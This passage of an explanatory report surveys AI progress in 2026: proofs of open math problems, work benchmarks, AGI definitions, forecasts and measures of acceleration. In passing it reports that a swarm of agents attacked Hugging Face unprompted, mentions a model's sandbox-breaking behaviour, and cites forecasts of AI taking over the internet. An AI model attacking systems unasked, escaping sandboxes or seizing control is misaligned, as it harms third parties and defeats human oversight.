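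OpenAI's results involved less human help. In September its AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, the result is that under certain conditions the speed of a three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time.

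Then, on October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) puts the number of problems posed at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. These were research problems, and a mathematician who settled a few dozen of them in a career would have done very well.

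There have been fewer such results in physics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model solved two open problems about black holes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains them. A 1983 result showed that black holes form abruptly as certain model universes heat up, but it covered only large ones. In 2003 physicists began the calculation for very small universes and found it too laborious to finish. Fable 5.2 finished it, largely on its own, and black holes form abruptly in those universes too. The second result is the exact limit of a technique that physicists had used for more than 15 years to rule out theories of quantum gravity in a simplified universe.

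### Paid work and everyday tasks

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for relying on models to catch their own mistakes.

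One organization chose both the tasks and the standard, so the exact figures may not apply to other workplaces. The gap between the two models is more informative, because they roughly tie on Epoch's own index of benchmarks but score 17 points apart on its actual work. The benchmarks must therefore fail to measure something that matters in that work.

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). It has 240 real freelance projects, worth about $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. For each project, human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

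In October 2025 the best agent, from the startup Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* reports that the agents earned $1,810, or 1.3% of the money on offer, which suggests the projects they completed were mostly the cheaper ones. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

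The Center for AI Safety paired the mid-2026 models with stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, so better models account for only part of that rise. Still, a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months is very large for work that people, rather than a program, have to judge.

Other recent tests show weaker results. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on November 2, with long assignments in eleven valuable fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. In one assignment, a fund is buying a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in law and finance, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which updated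 the ranking on November 26, places GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering.

ShellBench tests AI agents on personal chores in a simulated mess of emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, and UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that in 79.5% of cases they didn't account for a child needing to be picked up from school. The researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded on all three runs for fewer than half of the tasks.

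Models seem to do best when the problem is completely stated and there is a definite way to check the answer. They do worse when they have to work out what matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent with very little wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This can't be the whole explanation, because programs are also easy to test, yet GPT-6 Astra does not lead in software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A company's choice of what to train for probably matters too.

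### Is solving problems enough?

Some people see these results as superintelligence arriving one field at a time. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. The futurist Ramez Naam thinks that narrow superintelligence already exists in games and is now arriving in the most formal parts of mathematics. In such fields, a computer can generate unlimited training data and check the answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. Naam doesn't expect superhuman mathematics to bring superhuman judgment elsewhere automatically, because current models need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn from ongoing experience. The best evidence against his caution is the Remote Labor Index, where scores have risen quickly even though the work is much harder to check.

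The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, doubts that AI has mastered even mathematics. Mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation. Machines took that over in the twentieth century, and software has since automated most routine formula manipulation. Ord sees proof as the next activity to be automated, but he considers two others deeper: choosing which questions to ask and opening new fields.

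Choosing questions is hard because there are so many bad ones. If a line of text has 80 characters and there are 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10^136 possible lines, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still too many meaningful ones to examine. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through them in turn. Human mathematicians somehow go almost straight to them. Ord has seen very little evidence either way on whether AI can do the same, and he notes that developers have no good benchmark for this skill and no reliable reward for training it.

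He also tries to measure how much of the work is in asking the question. Suppose a theorem takes 200 bits to write down. Asking whether it is true already supplies 199 of them, and the answer supplies the last. However, bits of information don't measure effort. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, but it took 167 years to determine whether it is true.

His argument about new fields is stronger. Someone could have explained the key ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, with drawings in the sand, but nobody thought of them for about two thousand years. A more persistent worker would not have found them by finishing a long proof.

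Ord published this on August 23, 2026, before that autumn's results. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replies that AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem (he means Navier–Stokes, which took 88 hours) without the abilities that Ord finds missing. If so, those abilities are less necessary for great results than most people would have guessed. Patel doesn't dispute that they matter, and he agrees that inventing topology or group theory is worth far more than settling a typical conjecture. But his main interest is AI research, where he thinks solving well-defined problems counts for more.

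So the two disagree less than they first seem to. People posed all of the autumn's famous problems, so Ord's claim about questions still stands. The Riemann proof may still count against him on another point, because he also lists powerful new methods and abstractions as important kinds of mathematical work. A problem that went unsolved for so long probably required some, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the proof. Until they do, it is hard to say how much new theory Claude built and how much Alpöge did.

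### Which definitions do current systems meet?

The table applies the main definitions of superintelligence, and two of AGI, to the models that outsiders can test.

| Definition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2025 | Yes | AI has made new discoveries in mathematics and physics |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | In part | It beats the best people in parts of mathematics, but not in most relevant fields |
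| Morris and colleagues | In part | It is superhuman at some narrow tasks, but not across a wide range |
| Patel | No | Experts are still better in law, finance and much research |
| Sutskever | No | Models can't yet learn any job by doing it |
| Good; Bostrom; Future of Life Institute | No | Too many fields remain in which people do better |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | Large groups of experts still win at most tasks |
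| OpenAI's charter (AGI) | No | Professionals still do better on most freelance projects |
| Mollick (AGI) | Almost | It matches experts at many computer tasks, with large gaps |

The last row comes from Ethan Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as AI that can match most human experts in most kinds of mental work done on a computer. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and it wrote six playable games on the first try. He still calls the model only "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. OpenAI's Greg Brockman went further and said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI is here, as Latent Space reported.

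Some of these verdicts are close. An AI as good as the typical freelancer would match or beat a randomly chosen one about half the time, so 41.3% puts Fable 5.2 just below the 50th percentile of skilled adults, where Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level begins. This estimate assumes that the professionals' work in the index is typical, and it treats a very uneven performer as if it were a mediocre one. The Riemann hypothesis is a partial exception to the verdict on Genewein and colleagues' definition, because Claude and a single mathematician succeeded on a problem that an entire research field had failed to solve for more than a century.

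Under the stricter definitions, how far AI surpasses people at the tasks it does best hardly matters any more. Proving another famous conjecture would not bring Fable 5.2 closer to Bostrom's "practically every field", but becoming reliable at everyday tasks, such as remembering the school pick-up, might. When AI meets these definitions therefore depends on its weakest abilities, which get far less attention than its strongest.

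AI's abilities are also so uneven that it has surpassed everyone in parts of mathematics before matching an ordinary professional at most freelance work, whereas people usually expect AI to match humans at most things first and surpass them later. If AI does reach the human level at the last tasks where it is weak, it will probably be far above that level at many others by then, so the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short.

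## What have leading figures said about the pace of progress?

The heads of the two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both say that progress sped up during 2026. Several well-known forecasters agree, and some of them changed their minds only in November. Others expect full automation to take until about 2040, or doubt that current methods will achieve it.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

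The claim that AI progress is "accelerating" can mean several things. Suppose we measure AI by the length of task it can complete, and today's best model can complete tasks that are an hour long.

"Progress is fast" means only that a lot has changed in a short time. "Progress is exponential" means that the measure doubles in a fixed period. If that period is six months, models that start with one-hour tasks will complete 16-hour tasks in two years. "The rate is rising" means that the doublings come closer together. If the period dropped to three months, the same two years would bring 256-hour tasks, or more than six weeks of full-time work. "Superintelligence will arrive by 2030" is a different claim because it requires a view of how far AI still has to go and what would count as arriving.

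People often mistake exponential growth for a rising growth rate. An increase from 8 hours to 16 is eight times as large as one from 1 to 2, so progress seems to speed up even though the doubling time hasn't changed. "Acceleration" is clearer when it refers only to a rise in the rate itself, which here means a shorter doubling time. Steady doubling could be enough to meet a forecast's early date, and accelerating progress could still miss it if the remaining tasks are much harder.

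### Altman and Amodei

Altman has made all four claims. He wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. If that means 2,000 to 4,000 days, the range runs from early 2030 to late 2035. A year later he said he would be "very surprised" if there were no extraordinarily capable models by 2030 that could do things people can't (Fortune, 2025). In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away (The News International, *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028*, 2026). He added, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration" (CIOL, *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

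Altman's best-known statement about the speed of progress is ambiguous. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that technological progress "will keep accelerating", but he also called it "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That describes an exponential with a constant doubling time, which looks the same from every point on it. He did think the rate would change if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, and he called the help they already got from AI a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. By December 1, 2026, he had dropped the condition. At a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, he spoke of "how much it accelerated this year" and said he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

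Altman's statements about AGI are harder to reconcile. Aivora AI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* (2026) quotes him telling Forbes early in the year, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, disagreed, and Altman then explained that he had meant it as a "spiritual" statement. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July he said the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived. In August he told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, said the company was about 80% of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that no scale exists for measuring that 80%. OpenAI can't have basically built AGI early in the year and been only 80% of the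 way there in August, so Altman used the term loosely at least once.

Amodei's position has changed. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2025, according to Lockwood, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described steady progress, "a smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities. He also warned of a possible acceleration, since AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help.

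By September 2026, Amodei thought the acceleration had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, he added that "everything is happening faster". Anyone with a good measure of progress can check his claim, because he says roughly when the rate changed.

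Amodei also changed his mind about slowing down. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he wants speed limits, though not a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. One reason for the change is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet by infecting its computers.

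Altman supports slowing down too, but he has said that "pacing" doesn't mean stopping. In a September post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals 'two ways AI progress could go very badly'*, he wrote that "Progress has been rapid and will continue to be", claiming that progress is fast but not that it is accelerating.

### Other company leaders

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been more cautious. In 2025 he expected AGI to start to emerge between 2030 and 2035. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, said at Stanford in March 2024 that within five years AI would do well on every test people could give it. He acknowledged that AGI might be much further off under other definitions.

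When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's plans for personal superintelligence in July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" but gave no date. He said Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, a process he called "slow for now, but undeniable". He was describing a cause of future acceleration and didn't say that the overall pace of progress had already increased.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks in white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months. A Fortune headline described this as "all white-collar work", which is a much bigger claim because jobs can survive the automation of most of their tasks if the rest still need a person.

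### Researchers and forecasters

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and they disagree about how close human-level AI is. In May 2023 Hinton said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Bengio gave the same range for human-level AI that August, with 90% confidence. LeCun said in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. He thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world and can't get it from text, so he considers faster progress on them mostly irrelevant to reaching human-level AI.

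The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027. The group then moved its estimates later. By the autumn of 2026, Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had a median estimate of about 2030 for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that can do all parts of AI research. In November he moved it to 2027. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion, a runaway version of recursive self-improvement, would apparently "be happening in 2027 after all". Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these statements, reports that Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one that occurred at only about 4%.

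The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The biggest reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland notes that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is wide, so a forecast that relies on the middle of it could change again.

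Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, also made new predictions in November. He expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause. Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away, reversed his view the same month. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

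These forecasters didn't change their minds independently, so the shift is weaker evidence than it looks. Patel cites the METR report as well, along with figures from OpenAI and Anthropic and the year's results in mathematics. If METR's estimate turned out to be too high, several of these forecasts would weaken together. Mowshowitz thinks much of the evidence was available months earlier and that these forecasters were catching up. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year when it is only a possibility.

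Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla constants, remains unconvinced. In a debate on Patel's podcast on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He and Patel had seen the same evidence by then, and they disagree mostly about whether AI research can speed up without other inputs, such as computing power, growing as quickly.

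CBS News quotes two others who expect a longer wait. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says current AI systems are "nowhere near" matching people's general capabilities. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks comprehensive human-level skill will take years, if not decades.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, objects to extrapolating from recent AI progress. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in the spring of 2026, he calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A 7-pound baby may double its weight in its first four months, and at that rate it would pass a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday, but nobody expects the growth to continue. Marcus expects AI progress to slow eventually because of shortages of energy or chips, or because answers in less formal fields are hard to check. This is a good argument against extending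 a curve forever, but a much weaker one against a forecast for the next two years, because we know in advance how a baby's growth will slow and don't know this for AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that economic and social transformation would take decades. In their view, it is limited by how fast people and organizations can change, even when AI's abilities improve quickly. They could therefore accept most of what Altman and Amodei say about the pace of research and still disagree with them about its effects.

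The table lists the main forecasts. Where a speaker gave a number of years, it shows the resulting dates.

| Speaker | Date | Type of claim | What was to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Sept 2024 | Date | Superintelligence | About 2030–2035, maybe later |
| Altman | June 2025 | Exponential | AI finds novel insights; robots do real-world tasks | 2026; 2027 |
| Altman | Feb 2026 | Date | Early versions of superintelligence | About 2028 |
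| Altman | Dec 2026 | Rising rate | Another acceleration | 2027 |
| Amodei | Jan 2025 | Date | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 |
| Amodei | Sept 2026 | Rising rate | A swarm of agents could take over the internet | March–Sept 2027 |
| Hassabis | 2025 | Date | AGI starts to emerge | 2030–2035 |
| Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Self-improvement has begun | Superintelligence | No date |
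| Suleyman | Feb 2026 | Date | AI automates most white-collar tasks | Feb–Aug 2027 |
| Huang | March 2024 | Date | AI does well on every test | 2029 |
| Hinton | May 2023 | Date | AI smarter than people | 2028–2043 |
| Bengio | Aug 2023 | Date | Human-level AI | 2028–2043 |
| LeCun | March 2024 | Date | Human-level AI | 2034 at the earliest |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | Slow effects | Economic transformation | Decades |
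| Marcus | Spring 2026 | Exponentials end | Doubling stops | No date |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2026 | Rising rate | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | Rising rate | Potential AI takeover | May–Nov 2027 |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | Rising rate | AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | Date | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

### How earlier predictions turned out

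Some of the most confident optimists expected progress too soon. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists ten years later. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of scans. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than people within two years. Two years later, the best AI agents were completing about one in six freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

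Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", as Futurism reported. That October, the best agent on the same index completed 2.5% of projects. Programming was the main exception, where the optimists did better. In March 2025, Amodei predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In June 2026, he claimed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were writing "most of the code at major AI companies". His forecast was too early and too sweeping, but it came closer than many programmers had expected.

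Altman correctly forecast that 2026 would bring systems capable of novel insights, and the autumn's results in mathematics went well beyond that. According to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*, OpenAI had also set itself two targets: an AI that could assist with research as well as an intern by September 2026, and one that could do research entirely on its own by March 2028. In late August, the Japanese site Ledge.ai (2026) reported that the company's Astra model was already at intern level, but no agreed test for that level exists, so OpenAI was largely judging its own progress.

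Sceptics and cautious forecasters have also been badly wrong. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In February 2022 Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

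To his credit, Marcus made a checkable prediction that Anthropic's Mythos model would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, scored 15.8% that summer, so he was probably right about the 20% limit. He also offered the prediction as a reason not to panic, but by November Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on well-defined problems and overestimate how quickly it would change jobs and the economy. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, Altman thought AI would quickly upend the software industry. In August 2026 he admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). In an example that illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, he said that he has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but still clicks through his email, copies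 and pastes, and keeps to-do lists much as he did twenty years ago.

These are only a few famous predictions, and people tend to remember the ones that went badly wrong. Still, the pattern suggests that forecasts of automated AI research deserve to be taken more seriously than forecasts that AI will soon replace most office workers. It also gives some reason to doubt early dates for superintelligence under the stricter definitions, which require AI to be good at messy everyday work.

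Mowshowitz argues that past failures don't matter much and that people should focus on what happens next. That is fair when a forecaster gives reasons that others can examine, but when we are asked to take a forecast largely on trust, the forecaster's record is one of the few things we can check. OpenAI made a similar point about the whole field in 2023, writing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that "most expert predictions have been wrong so far".

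### What the speakers stand to gain

Executives benefit when investors and customers believe that superintelligence is near. TechSpot noted that OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion when Altman wrote about "a few thousand days". Huang's company sells AI chips, and Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to go public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and argues that the company shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself.

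A strong incentive to make a claim reduces what we can learn from it, because whether the speaker makes it then depends less on whether it is true. The claim may still be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chief executive would say superintelligence is near 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought the claim 50% likely should then move only to 53%. If the chief executive would say it 40% of the time if it were true and 10% if it weren't, the same listener should move to 80%.

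Calls for limits seem to go against the executives' interests, so they might deserve more weight. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the suspicion that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and argues that Amodei is close to the technology and feels obliged to describe what is coming. Amodei published the second essay after Anthropic's shares had begun trading, which is evidence against the theory that he was only promoting the sale. However, warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control also advertises its power. And if every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that is behind could want the leaders to slow down so that it can catch up, which may be relevant to Musk's response, "Dario is right".

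Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of leaders' views than essays. OpenAI said that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September to improve safety and security, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays suggest that both companies take the risks seriously, but they are short, and neither company stopped releasing new models that autumn. They are also better evidence of worry about safety than of any particular rate of progress.

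Critics and campaigners also have interests. Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and he says the recent success of coding tools vindicates that view. LeCun founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which sells training tasks for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in automation even though he expects it to take longer. Groups that warn of catastrophe get more attention and donations when it seems close. But Kokotajlo was willing to give up OpenAI shares worth most of his family's wealth to criticize the company freely, which is strong evidence that he means what he says.

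Even a sincere forecast can be wrong. Most people who found AI companies, or leave them to warn the public, already expected AI to become extremely powerful. Amodei joined the field in 2014 because early progress had convinced him that AI would transform medicine. The leaders therefore agree partly because people with this expectation are more likely to choose such careers. But their companies have unreleased models and internal data that outsiders lack, so their statements deserve some weight, and more when they publish figures that others can check.

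## Do measurements show progress speeding up?

Yes, the main measures of AI ability began to rise faster in late 2024. Public models give weaker evidence of a further speed-up in 2026, partly because the best of them now score too high for the tests to measure their ability accurately. People also disagree about how far gains on these tests carry over to ordinary work.

### What counts as speeding up

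Whether a curve bends upwards depends on the scale of its vertical axis. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 7 months, it grows 3.3-fold a year. That steady growth curves upwards on a linear scale but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height.

On a logarithmic chart, growth is accelerating only if the line gets steeper. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of 7 months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, possibly falling to 4 months in 2024. That fall would raise growth from 3.3-fold to 8-fold a year and make the line 1.75 times as steep.

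A log scale makes sense if going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is about as hard for AI as going from eight hours to sixteen. If the later doublings are harder, a straight line on the log chart hides some acceleration, and if they are easier, it hides a slowdown. Percentage scores can also mislead, because a model that goes from 90% to 95% on a test has halved its errors but looks on a chart as if it has almost stopped improving.

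### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because models soon outgrow any single benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many of them with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who took different tests. The basic formula is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test item, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88%.

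In the ECI, the items are whole benchmarks. A program searches for the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The ECI can therefore compare two models that share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks each was tested on.

The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A score of 160 means little by itself. On any given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so if a model line-up gains 14 points every year, its odds of success grow exponentially. Progress is accelerating only if the yearly gain increases.

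### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks in a unit that people can understand, the time they take a human professional. It hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks such as implementing a function or training a classifier. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of the 228 tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead.

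Each AI then attempts every task several times, a program scores the results, and METR fits a curve for the probability of success p on tasks of length t:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The constant α is larger for better models, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a hypothetical model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. The right-hand side is zero at 128 minutes, so the model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of that length. This is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, and it succeeds about 24% of the time on 8-hour tasks.

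The horizon measures how hard tasks are for people, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

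The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the measured horizons: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1 and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. This looks like acceleration, but the comparison relies on three models, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain.

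### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more careful test using four measures. They were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index that it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | Formula | How the rate of progress behaves |
|---|---|---|
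| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Changes once, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Stays constant or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises as a power of time |
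| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Because the time horizon is already on a log scale, the exponential curve there means that the horizon itself grows doubly exponentially.

A flexible curve can always match past data at least as well as a simpler one it includes as a special case, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors in its predictions for the next six months, a period chosen in advance. It then added one more observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. It also checked whether dropping individual data points changed which curve predicted best, and tried four ways of selecting models, such as counting only those that set a record.

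Progress on three of the four measures sped up after 2023 instead of following a single straight line. Separating reasoning models from other models best described the trend across those three measures. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as the others.

Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, followed by steady progress at the new rate. If AI's improvements to itself compounded, we would expect the curve to keep bending upwards, as the last four curves in the table do. Some of the curves with a continuously rising rate predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly finds that, for the time horizon alone, four growth curves fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. There is good evidence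 that progress sped up, but much less about whether it is still speeding up.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

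### The evidence from 2026

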